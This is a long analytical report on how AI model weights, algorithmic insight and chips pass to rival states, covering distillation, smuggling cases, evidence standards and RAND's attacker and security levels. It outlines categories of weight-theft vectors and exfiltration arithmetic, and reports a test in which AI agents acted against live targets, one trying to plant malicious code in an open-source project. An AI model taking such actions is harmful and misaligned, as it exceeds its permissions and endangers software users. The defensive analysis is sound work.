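# AI technology transfer to state adversaries: model theft, chip diversion and how to assess them

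## What can be transferred, and the parts of a threat model

Technology transfer is the movement of a technology, or the know-how behind it, from one holder to another. In artificial intelligence, much of it is ordinary business, in which companies sell chips, rent out computing time, publish models and hire engineers from abroad. Governments object to transfers that strengthen a state they regard as hostile. That state's agencies or firms may have stolen the technology, smuggled it, copied it against the owner's terms, or bought it openly. The best-documented such dispute is between the United States and China.

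### How a model is made and run

A leading AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of different strengths. These strengths are numbers called the model's *weights*. In *training*, computers show the network examples, measure its mistakes and adjust the weights to reduce those mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the science, the heaviest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Later stages refine the model, for instance by rewarding correct answers in mathematics or code.

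A trained model is a file. To run it, which is called *inference*, an operator loads the file onto chips and passes a request through it. One request uses very little computing capacity, or *compute*, next to training, though newer "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, need more for each request. Training and inference both run mostly on graphics processing units, chips that do very many calculations at once. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones.

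### Four assets that depend on one another

A state seeking AI capability from abroad may want model weights, algorithmic insight, chips, access to chips owned by others, or the means of making chips.

Stealing a model's weights is the quickest way to acquire its capabilities. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, describes them as the culmination of everything that goes into training, from data and compute to ideas. A thief with the weights file skips all of that and needs only the compute to run the model and its architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, which the thief may be able to infer from the file itself. According to RAND, training OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. But that is the price of one short exchange. A ministry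 would need a data centre full of chips to serve millions of people or run thousands of copies around the clock, and without one it could use the stolen model only on a small scale.

How much a thief gains also depends on which models are freely available. The best open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Theft can therefore put a state several months ahead of what it could download, and can also give it models that a company has kept for its own use. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that even countries without advanced chips can download smaller models and run them on conventional servers.

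*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic insight as the novel techniques, methods or design knowledge that materially improve AI systems. It ranges from the transformer, the network design behind most leading models, to small prompting tricks. Model weights can fill terabytes, but participants in the RAND workshop behind the study said that an insight as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call. Stealing weights gives the thief one model that is ready to run, while insight makes it possible to build several generations of models, provided the recipient has the chips, data and engineers to act on it.

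Insight cuts the number of chips a developer needs, and the arithmetic is simple. If a new method is *f* times as efficient as the old one, a training run that once took *C* operations now takes *C*/*f*. With *f* = 3, a third of the chips will produce the same model in the same time. Researchers disagree about how fast *f* grows:

- Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a halving of the required compute about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which comes to roughly threefold a year.
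- The research group behind Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts it at about sixfold a year.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) arrives at 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025. It includes the later stages of training, and it follows the cheapest model yet to reach each level of capability.

The MIRI measure comes closest to the situation of a state trying to catch up, but it includes any gains followers made by training on the leaders' outputs, so it does not isolate the effect of better methods.

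A state that steals insight still needs chips. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that *f* can depend on scale. They trained transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network, at a range of sizes and compared the compute each needed to reach the same performance. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much as the transformer at a modest level of performance and 29 times as much at a more demanding one. The gain from smaller refinements to transformers since 2017 hardly changed with size. Their largest networks had under 30 million weights, tiny by current standards, so applying these results to frontier models is extrapolation. If the pattern holds, the same stolen idea is more useful to a state that already has many chips.

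The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on compute for the final training run of its V3 model, and commentators often cite this figure to draw the opposite lesson. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that it excludes earlier research and experiments, and that analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

A thief can copy a file and leave the original in place, but a chip is a physical object that someone has to carry across a border, unless the user rents it where it is. *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026), a report by the US House Select Committee on China, lists both smuggling and lawful purchase among China's sources of chips. As an example of renting, it cites press reports that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was deploying about 36,000 advanced Nvidia chips in Malaysia through a cloud company.

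Chipmaking technology underlies everything else. It covers the machines that print and etch circuits, the software for designing them, and the production of the fast memory that AI chips require. It takes the longest to produce benefits, but a state that masters it no longer has to import chips. The committee found that China spent $38 billion in 2024 on products and services from the major foreign toolmakers. It also cited an estimate by US officials that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make at most about 200,000 advanced ones in 2025. Even after a machine is installed, its owner depends on suppliers for spare parts, software updates and repairs.

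Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. The copier gets a large set of answers rather than the file or the recipe, and still needs chips to train its own model on them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that distillation cannot by itself surpass the best existing model, because it requires a stronger model to learn from. It can, however, spread that model's abilities quickly.

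Export controls require a government licence before anyone may send listed goods or technology to certain countries or users. They mainly affect chips and chipmaking. American controls are narrower than people tend to assume. The committee reported in April 2026 that they covered only the most advanced data-centre chips, applied to many chipmaking machines only when the buyer was on a restricted list, and did not stop Chinese firms from renting controlled chips abroad. Washington and Beijing describe the purpose of the controls differently. The Jamestown Foundation's *The Shapeshifting Evolution of Chinese Technology Acquisition* gives Washington's aim as keeping American technology out of China's military build-up and apparatus of repression. Beijing has complained for decades that the controls exist to hold back its growth, and Xi Jinping told President Biden that the Chinese people's right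 to development "is inalienable and cannot be ignored".

### Five questions

Software engineers use threat modelling to work out in advance how somebody could attack what they are building. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* reduces it to four questions: what the team is building, how it could fail, what the team will do to prevent that, and whether the work was good enough. These questions suit a team that can look inside its own product. An analyst of technology transfer usually works from outside, relying on other people's claims, so a threat model for that job is better put as five questions: what is taken, by whom, through which channel, for what use, and how do we know?

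Each threat then fills one row of a table. The row below covers Operation Gatekeeper, an American smuggling case, as the House committee describes it.

| What is taken | By whom | Channel | Use | How we know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 chips worth at least $160 million, including attempted exports | One admitted smuggler and two accused; no final buyer named | Smuggling to China: warehouse workers put an invented brand on the chips and declared them as "adapters" | Unknown | One guilty plea, December 2025; charges against the other two |

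The guilty plea is strong evidence that smuggling took place, but it does not establish how many of the chips arrived, because the $160 million includes attempts. It also gives no reason to write "military" in the fourth column, which would require separate evidence about the buyer. Most rows in this field similarly have one or two firm entries and then a guess.

The "by whom" part of a threat model can be broken down further. The UK government's *Cyber Primer*, a military introduction to the subject, assesses a threat by the actor's intent, capability and opportunity. It calls threat the "sum" of these, but also warns that a capability may exist without any intent or opportunity to use it. A product would therefore be more accurate, since the threat is small if any one factor is close to zero, whatever the other two are. The UK Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* also considers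 intent and capability, but uses the target's vulnerability instead of opportunity.

With AI, ability includes both the skill to steal the technology and the resources to use it. A state may have hackers good enough to take a model's weights (RAND sorts attackers into five classes by this sort of skill) but too few chips to do much with them. It is easy to read too much into statements of intent. According to the House committee, Xi called in April 2025 for a hardware and software system that China completely controls. He was declaring an intent to become self-reliant, which a state can pursue by funding its own laboratories, so the statement is weak evidence of a plan to steal any particular model. The holder of the technology can do more about opportunity than about ability or intent.

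### Theft, breach of contract, breach of export law, lawful acquisition

The word "stealing" covers four legally different things in public debate.

Theft is taking what the owner has kept secret. In January 2026 an American court convicted a former Google engineer on 14 counts of economic espionage and trade secret theft. The engineer had taken more than 1,000 files on the company's AI supercomputing infrastructure while secretly serving as chief technology officer of a start-up in China.

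Using a service in ways its terms forbid is a breach of contract, and most disputed distillation begins as one. The American developer Anthropic has accused three Chinese firms, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of running over 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The House committee repeats the accusation but includes no reply from any of the three. Just Security, a law and policy journal, observes that distillation is an established and often legitimate technique. The complaint concerns the false accounts and the evasion of defences. Such fraud may also break criminal law. The committee wants prosecutors to review suitable cases under the espionage and computer fraud statutes, but it concedes that existing law does not always clearly cover newer conduct.

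Breaching export law means moving controlled goods without the required licence, as in Operation Gatekeeper. The offence is against the state that made the rule, and the manufacturer loses nothing if the smuggler paid full price for every chip.

Lawful acquisition covers the many remaining transfers, such as downloading open weights, renting chips in Malaysia and buying machines that no rule restricts. Since January 2026 it has also included buying Nvidia's H200 chip under a licence from the US Commerce Department. Months earlier, the department would have started from a presumption of denying a licence for the same sale, so a transfer's category can change even when the chip and the buyer stay the same.

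The House committee acknowledges that it uses "steal" in a "broader strategic sense" that includes conduct which may not be unlawful. Other sources blur the categories without saying so. An April 2026 White House memorandum on distillation, as quoted by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, accuses "foreign entities, principally based in China" of campaigns "to distill U.S. frontier AI systems". A Washington Examiner story published the same day as the memorandum, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), attributed the campaigns to China itself in its headline and called them theft. The story also described the entities as cracking into American networks, which distillation does not require, because a distiller can send questions through the same interface as any paying customer.

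A company can sue over a broken contract or close the account, and a prosecutor can charge a smuggler, but only a legislature or regulator can act against a lawful purchase. An analyst who counts all four as theft will overestimate what better security could prevent.

### Adversaries and partners

"Adversary" describes how one state sees its relation to another. The United States sees China as an adversary and the Netherlands, home of the toolmaker ASML, as a partner, while China sees the United States as using its hold on technology to keep China down. Relations can also be mixed. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, yet China's share of ASML's sales of the next most advanced kind rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 70 percent in 2024, by the House committee's figures. Diversion can also run through a partner's territory.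 Smugglers have sent chips through Singapore, and Singapore's police have carried out raids and arrests over it.

Relations between states change, and transferred technology cannot be taken back when they do. A threat model should therefore name both states, include a date, and account for the possibility that today's partner will be a rival by the time a chip factory is running.

### Where the evidence comes from

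Nearly all public information about these transfers comes from American agencies, companies and courts. Courts produce the best-tested evidence, but only about people whom investigators caught and could bring to trial. Companies can see what happens on their own systems, but some stand to gain if governments restrict their competitors. The House committee's report follows each of its eight findings with a recommendation, usually to pass a bill, so it is advocacy as well as investigation. Many of the facts in it rest on court filings and named press reports, so the advocacy is not a reason to dismiss them.

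Governments also choose what to reveal. The UK government notes that naming a state as responsible for a cyberattack requires substantial evidence and "may be considered a political act", so a government may stay silent about a guilty state for diplomatic reasons. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes a few advanced techniques because several experts testified that states had used them, though no evidence of this was publicly available. Outsiders also know little about the models that companies run only internally, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which makes it hard to judge what a stolen one would be worth.

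The record is least complete for transfers that involve no Americans. A transfer from a European laboratory to a Gulf state, or from a Chinese firm to Russia, would seldom come before an American court or show up in an American company's logs. American companies have also reported activity from outside China, in statements that the House committee quotes. OpenAI traced some distillation on its platform to Russia, and Google said that the attempts against its models were not limited to China.

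## How to judge a claim that technology was taken

The last question in a threat model is how we know, and the answer determines how far we can rely on the other four. The table below ranks nine kinds of evidence, roughly from strongest to weakest, for a claim that a named person or firm took a particular thing.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it usually leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction at trial | That a named person committed a defined crime, beyond reasonable doubt | Anything outside the definition of the crime, such as who ended up using the goods |
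| Guilty plea | That the defendant admits certain acts | The guilt of everyone else |
| Indictment | That a grand jury found probable cause for a charge | Whether the charge is true |
| Government advisory | What agencies will assert in public, sometimes with technical detail | Most of the evidence behind it |
| Intelligence assessment | A judgement, ideally with a stated likelihood and confidence | The sources, which are usually secret |
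| Company account data | How certain accounts behaved on the company's own systems | Who ran the accounts, and what they did with the answers |
| Investigative reporting | What participants, contracts and photographs reveal about a trade | How typical the case is, and how reliable unnamed sources are |
| Trade and procurement records | What somebody declared, ordered or asked to buy | Whether the declaration was true and the goods arrived |
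| Statistical estimate | A plausible range for a total | Every individual case |

The ranking of evidence depends on the question. A conviction settles one case but does not show the total, for which a statistical estimate may be the only evidence. An advisory that only repeats a company's findings is no stronger than the company's logs.

Convictions come first because a jury has accepted the evidence after a defence lawyer attacked it, but later rulings can overturn them. In January 2026 a jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding on 14 counts, seven of them for economic espionage, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The espionage counts required a link to a foreign government. In August the judge acquitted Ding of them, ruling that the evidence did not prove intentional collusion with the Chinese government, but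 upheld the conviction for theft (Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Ding is appealing the theft conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Two months after the acquittal, China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) still described Ding as convicted of economic espionage. Anyone citing a verdict should first check for later rulings.

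A guilty plea is usually part of a bargain, so the defendant may admit to less than happened.

An indictment is an accusation, not a finding of guilt. A federal grand jury has 23 members, and 12 votes are enough to indict. It normally hears only the prosecutor's evidence, and it decides whether there is probable cause for a trial, as the Administrative Office of the United States Courts' *Handbook for Federal Grand Jurors* explains. Official announcements can obscure this. The headline of the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) correctly calls the three "charged", but the line beneath it begins "The Defendants Conspired", which states the allegation as fact. An indictment still deserves more weight than a press report, because the prosecutors expect to have to prove it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale*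 (2026), an estimate of chip smuggling, assumes that at least half of the servers in one indictment reached China, but allows for the possibility that none did in a case known from the press.

Governments rarely show their reasoning when they publicly accuse another state. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, a study by the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, found that only some of the public statements it examined mentioned evidence and very few gave a likelihood or level of confidence.

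Trade records have a different weakness, since smugglers can falsify them. In Operation Gatekeeper, smugglers shipped the chips as "adapters", so a search of customs data for AI chips would have missed them. A gap between what a company imported and what inspectors later found in its data centres is stronger evidence, but the missing chips could be in a warehouse or a third country. A military university's tender for Nvidia chips is evidence that the university wanted them, but it doesn't show whether anyone delivered them.

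### Likelihood and confidence

Intelligence agencies describe their uncertainty on two scales. *Likelihood* is the chance that a statement is true. *Confidence* is how solid the basis for that judgement is. Someone who has tossed a coin thousands of times can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is 50 percent. Someone who has only heard a rumour that the coin is biased might also say 50 percent, but with low confidence, and a few tosses could change their estimate a lot.

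American and British rules for intelligence analysis both use fixed words for ranges of probability. The American rules are in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually known as ICD 203, a directive from the office that oversees US intelligence agencies. The British version, called the "probability yardstick", is in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

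| US term | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
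| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The British phrase "realistic possibility" is easy to misread. It means analysts think the claim is more probably false than true. "Likely" is also weaker than it sounds. In September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". If the agencies used the word as ICD 203 defines it, they left a 20 to 45 percent chance that the government did not know.

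The British system rates confidence as high, moderate or low. Analysts choose a rating based on the quality of their information, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. ICD 203 bases confidence on the quantity and quality of the sources and on the logic of the argument. It forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. A judgement about distillation might therefore read: "The firm probably trained its model on these answers. Our confidence is low, because all the logs come from one company and nobody outside the firm has seen its training data."

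The scales are less clear in practice than on paper. A paper from the National Intelligence University (2024), which teaches American intelligence officers, argues that the agencies had never clearly agreed on what confidence levels meant. It also points out that the two scales aren't fully independent, because it makes no sense to call an invasion "almost certain" and then declare low confidence in that judgement. Many analysts also ignore the official probability scale. A former US analyst who had written and edited thousands of assessments estimates, in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, that only a tiny percentage used it. So unless an official document includes the scale, "likely" may have only its ordinary English meaning.

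Some also dispute whether a scale for forecasts is suitable for judging who did something in the past, according to Dark Reading's *How to Identify a Cyber Adversary*. The British guidance does cover past events. But neither scale corresponds to a court's standard of proof, and ICD 203 does not apply to purely law-enforcement information.

Companies have borrowed terms such as "high confidence" but do not always define them. *Confidence assessment*, published by the security company Sophos, says that high confidence requires consistent, high-quality reporting from several sources, with few gaps, and that a judgement meeting this standard can still be wrong. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes three campaigns to specific laboratories "with high confidence" but does not define the term or give a likelihood.

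### Common errors

**Counting an attempt as a success.** Prosecutors often charge smugglers with conspiracy, which they can prove without showing that any chips arrived. The sign of this error is a headline that repeats a sum from the court papers but omits a qualifier such as "sought to export" or "including attempted exports". In the case of servers made by the American company Supermicro, for example, the well-known $2.5 billion figure is the value of sales to a middleman. Epoch AI reads the indictment as explicitly placing only $510 million worth of servers in China.

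A smuggled server can be counted twice because it passes through several hands. Prosecutors may count it when it leaves an American supplier, and reporters may count it again when it reaches a Chinese market. A total that combines cases from both ends of the supply chain over the same months is therefore suspect. The same can happen with claims. Anthropic's figure of 16 million exchanges appears in its own post, the House Select Committee's report and much of the press, but all of these repeat one observation by one company. Readers can avoid double counting by tracing each citation back to whoever first saw something.

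**Crediting a company's act to its government.** A claim that "China" took a technology may rest only on evidence about a firm or an employee. A government may know about an act, tolerate it, pay for it or order it, and each of these needs separate proof. In the Ding case, prosecutors showed that the engineer had praised Chinese policy to investors and applied to a talent programme sponsored by Shanghai's government, but the judge found the evidence of collusion insufficient. A government might later obtain whatever its companies hold, but that possibility doesn't establish who was behind the original act, which another government needs to know when deciding whether to retaliate.

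**Reading silence as safety.** "There is no evidence of theft" means little unless the speaker explains who looked and how. Suppose that thieves have succeeded *n* times and that each theft has a probability *d* of ever becoming known, independently of the others. The chance that the public has heard of none is then

(1 − *d*)ⁿ

With *d* at 25 percent, five successful thefts would all stay hidden about 24 percent of the time. With *d* at 10 percent, the figure is 59 percent. A lack of known cases is stronger evidence against a large campaign. At 25 percent, the chance that twenty thefts would all stay hidden is only 0.3 percent, so an analyst who believes in a large hidden campaign has to argue that detection is very poor. A lack of recent known cases is weaker evidence, because investigations take time and American grand juries work in secret.

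**Taking an interested party's word.** Anthropic competes with the laboratories it accuses, and its post about them also argues for export controls. It says that rapid Chinese progress doesn't show the controls are failing, because that progress depends in significant part on copying American models, and that the copying strengthens the case for controls because it requires advanced chips. This may be correct, but it lets the company argue for controls whether Chinese models are good or bad. Chip sellers have the opposite interest, since evidence of smuggling can lead to rules that reduce their sales. Accused firms have an obvious reason to deny the accusations.

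Officials may be seeking new powers. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report finding that much of China's apparent progress in AI "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". The report recommended measures to "impose costs on illicit extraction" and put some of its material in a classified annex, which the public cannot check.

A source's stake in a claim is a reason to look for a second source, though the victims of a theft often know the most about it. ICD 203 rightly has analysts describe a source's motivation and possible bias alongside its access. Statements against the speaker's interest deserve extra weight. For example, a chip seller's admission that smuggling is widespread would be far stronger evidence than a denial.

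### Base rates and independent signals

Company account data can also mislead because, when few accounts are copying a model, most of the accounts a detector flags may be false positives. Suppose that one account in 1,000 is copying a model, and that a detector flags 95 percent of copiers and 1 percent of everyone else. Among 100,000 accounts, it would flag 95 of the 100 copiers and 999 of the 99,900 other accounts. Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged accounts, about 9 percent, would be copiers.

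The detector is a good one. Copiers are just so rare that a small share of the honest accounts outnumbers nearly all of them. The share of copiers before any test is called the *base rate*, and the calculation is easiest in odds:

odds after the flag = odds before × (95% ÷ 1%)

A flag multiplies the odds that an account is a copier by 95, from 1:999 to 95:999. If investigators applied the same detector to a group in which one account in ten was a copier, perhaps the customers of a suspicious reseller, the odds would go from 1:9 to 95:9, and about 91 percent of the flagged accounts would be copiers. Readers therefore can't conclude much from a detector's accuracy unless they know which accounts investigators applied it to.

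Investigators can also combine signals. If a second signal is equally accurate and *independent* of the first, meaning that an honest account which trips one is no more likely to trip the other, it multiplies the odds by 95 again. About 90 percent of the accounts that trip both are copiers. But requiring both signals misses nearly a tenth of the copiers, who trip only one or neither.

A second signal adds much less if it is not independent of the first. Suppose both react to the same thing, such as traffic from a shared proxy service, and half of the honest accounts that trigger the first also trigger the second. Requiring both signals then raises the share of copiers among flagged accounts from 9 percent to only about 15 percent. Such overlap is plausible. Anthropic found that one proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers'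 requests, so an account could share an address and a payment method with a copier while its user was doing something else.

Anthropic based its attributions on several kinds of evidence. It compared internet addresses and the technical data attached to requests, and says it traced some accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek. It compared the timing of another campaign with MiniMax's public product plans. In some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms, which is probably the most independent check because it comes from different systems and staff. Outsiders can't quantify the combined strength of this evidence because Anthropic's post doesn't include the underlying logs or the rate of false alarms.

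## Assessing the risk that model weights are stolen

There is little public evidence about stolen model weights, so analysts mostly judge the risk by comparing what attackers can do with how well a developer guards its weights. They usually use the framework in RAND's 2024 report, which lists ways to steal weights and provides matching scales for attackers and defences.

### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

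An *attack vector* is a method that brings a thief closer to the weights. RAND's researchers identified 38 vectors in nine categories, using published incidents and interviews with 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies and six in government national-security posts. They included a method if they found a real case of its use against a digital system, if most experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely, or if several experts described cases that had never become public.

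| Category | Vectors | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using software flaws to make the victim's computers obey the attacker |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Getting hold of a legitimate user's log-in, or widening what it permits |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Breaking the system that decides who may enter |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Finding a misconfigured system or a less protected copy |
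| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Attacking machine-learning software, or imitating the model through its outputs |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping, or reaching machines that have no internet connection |
| Physical access | 7 | Anything from slipping into a building to a military takeover |
| Supply chain | 3 | Going through a supplier's equipment, code or staff |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing, extorting or planting people |

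Many of these are separate routes to the same file, so strong defenses in one category don't make up for weak defenses in another. Suppose a thief tries nine independent routes, eight of which work 1 percent of the time and the ninth 50 percent. The thief succeeds about 54 percent of the time. Blocking the first eight routes completely would lower that only to 50 percent, but halving the ninth route's success rate would lower it to 31 percent. An assessment that covers a company's software in detail but skips its suppliers may therefore miss most of the risk.

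### Five classes of attacker and five levels of defence

RAND sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, each with all the abilities of the classes below it. Each class has a corresponding security level, SL1 to SL5, that should probably stop attacks in that class.

| Attackers | Who they are | Matching defence | What the defence adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | SL1 | Standard security products and a reputable cloud provider |
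| OC2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts with moderate effort | SL2 | Industry best practice everywhere, and weights kept only on servers |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, insiders | SL3 | Few people with access, restricted ways of using the weights, two independent layers of security |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | SL4 | Critical protections built into hardware, four independent layers |
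| OC5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first | SL5 | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production use, eight independent layers |

The top two classes, OC4 and OC5, describe operations rather than countries. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a few at OC5. The same intelligence agency might therefore attack one laboratory at OC4 and another at OC5, depending on how badly its government wants the model. To judge whether China or the United States would mount an OC5 operation against a particular target, an analyst has to estimate what priority that state would give it.

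The researchers scored how feasible each attack vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They collected estimates from the experts, asked them to correct the draft scores, and held workshops where they could debate one another. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the final scores are a rough centre of opinion rather than a calculated average. The researchers discarded any opinion that a vector was impossible for a class of attacker that had already used it.

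These scores assume that the victim is an average technology company at SL1, so a high score for states does not mean that a state would probably succeed against a well-defended laboratory. An operation counts as a success if it gets the attacker closer to the weights, though stealing them may take several more steps. Each score also covers a single operation. If one operation has a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 65 percent.

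The scores also combine ability with willingness, because RAND counted a vector as feasible only if the attacker would accept its costs and risks. A state able to send armed men into a data centre could still get a low score because it would not dare. That judgement holds in peacetime, but an analyst modelling a war would need to redo it.

The researchers first assigned each security measure to the lowest security level whose matching attackers score above 1 on the vector it defends against. Eight vectors scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company preparing only for criminals could reasonably ignore them. The researchers then adjusted the levels in further rounds with the experts, partly to add layers of defence that back one another up.

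The experts agreed far more about criminals than about states. Their views on SL4 and SL5 ranged from believing that SL3 measures would be enough against everyone to believing that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND defines SL4 as a system that "can likely thwart" its attackers, but it defines SL5 more cautiously, as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. It also concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet build an SL5 system, and that doing so would probably take help from the national-security community.

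The scores date from 2024, and AI has since changed what small groups can do. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested models with safeguards switched off and internet access allowed. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is, the models acted against real targets on the live internet in ten of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It had picked the wrong project, so the case is evidence of initiative more than of skill. Still, it was an attempted supply-chain attack, one of the methods on which RAND's experts disagreed most. An assessment that uses the 2024 scores unchanged probably underrates the lower classes of attacker.

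### How long the file takes to leave

Weights are unusual among secrets because they are so large. The time needed to send them out is

time = (number of weights × bytes per weight × 8) ÷ bits per second

A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up about 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit a second, the speed of a good office connection, sending it takes 2.2 hours. At 10 megabits a second it takes 9.3 days, and at 1 megabit about three months. Storing each weight in two bytes doubles all of these times.

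This is why developers limit the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold weights. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists such limits among ten notable security controls and describes their purpose as making a large theft slower and easier to detect. The delay helps only if someone is monitoring the systems. RAND notes that most advanced intruders, the kind that states employ, remain in a network for years before anyone discovers them, which is far longer than the nine days they would need to wait.

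A tighter limit would help, but the developer still has to send answers to customers. A data centre answering 100,000 people at once, each receiving 50 tokens a second at roughly four bytes per token, would send out 160 megabits a second in text alone. A thief who could disguise a transfer as 1 percent of that traffic could take the whole terabyte in 58 days. The developer can make this harder by separating the machines that hold the weights from those that send out answers, and by checking that the outgoing data contains only answers.

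RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly painless, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Based on the arithmetic, their usefulness and burden seem to depend heavily on how a developer arranges its systems. A developer can set a very low limit on a machine that stores weights only if that machine does not also serve the public.

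A limit on the output rate also has to cover every copy of the weights, because a thief needs only the least protected one. RAND considers five settings in which developers keep or use weights: training, research, internal use, the public service, and installations run by another organisation. At SL4, RAND calls for output rate limits that are enforced in hardware, because an attacker who controls the software could switch off a software limit. Limiting network traffic does not stop someone from carrying out a disk, and it does not protect secrets that fit in a short document, including the algorithmic insight behind the next model.

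### Where the laboratories stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. It cited two people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Brianna Rosen, who used to work on the National Security Council and has researched how well the two companies protect themselves, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic disputed this description of the reviews, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not verify the report.

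Anthropic's objection is serious because much of the SL3 benchmark concerns things an outsider can't easily see, such as how many people are allowed to use the weights and whether two layers of security are independent. A reviewer without access could miss a control and rate security too low, or miss a gap and rate it too high.

The company's own documents, however, are consistent with the reviews. Anthropic protects its most capable models under ASL-3, a standard from its own scale (unrelated to RAND's SL3) that it designed to protect weights against non-state attackers. The August 2026 risk report keeps that scope, according to ai.rud.is. It covers criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but excludes sophisticated insiders and states that can combine previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer, itself included, meets the higher bar of protecting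 against the excluded attackers.

The exclusion of insiders matters because RAND's SL3 is supposed to cover them. The February report defines sophisticated insiders as people who have persistent access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process weights. A company that aims to stop criminals but not these insiders aims to meet most of SL3, which is close to what the *Financial Times* reported. Anthropic's actual defences could be better or worse than its stated aim. But the stated aim is an admission against the company's own interest, so it deserves more weight than a rating from unnamed sources.

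Outsiders can't take the comparison much further. The August report lists ten controls, including the limits on outgoing data and a rule that a second employee must approve access to weights. Anthropic redacted the caveats on six of them without saying which six. The redactions probably make sense for security, but they prevent readers from knowing how well the controls work. The report also covers events only up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, so it leaves out any later change in the defences.

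The three later accounts of the *Financial Times* story all rest on that report, so they count as one source. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) correctly gives the rating as at or below SL3 in the body, but its summary puts both companies below SL3. *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) usefully notes that the rating applies to the companies and not to particular models, since a laboratory may guard its newest model more closely than an old one.

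The reported ratings cover only two companies. Anthropic claims that no frontier developer can stop the most capable states, but it has direct knowledge only of its own security, so its view of Google, Meta or the Chinese laboratories is an outsider's opinion. The claim is most believable for OC5 attacks, because RAND found that nobody could yet build SL5. It doesn't show whether Google meets SL3 or SL4, and a threat model should leave a developer unrated when no one has published a rating. A threat model should also cover the developer's own government. RAND's analysis mostly assumes a foreign state working in secret, and RAND warns that weights are much harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services use the power of the state on their own soil.

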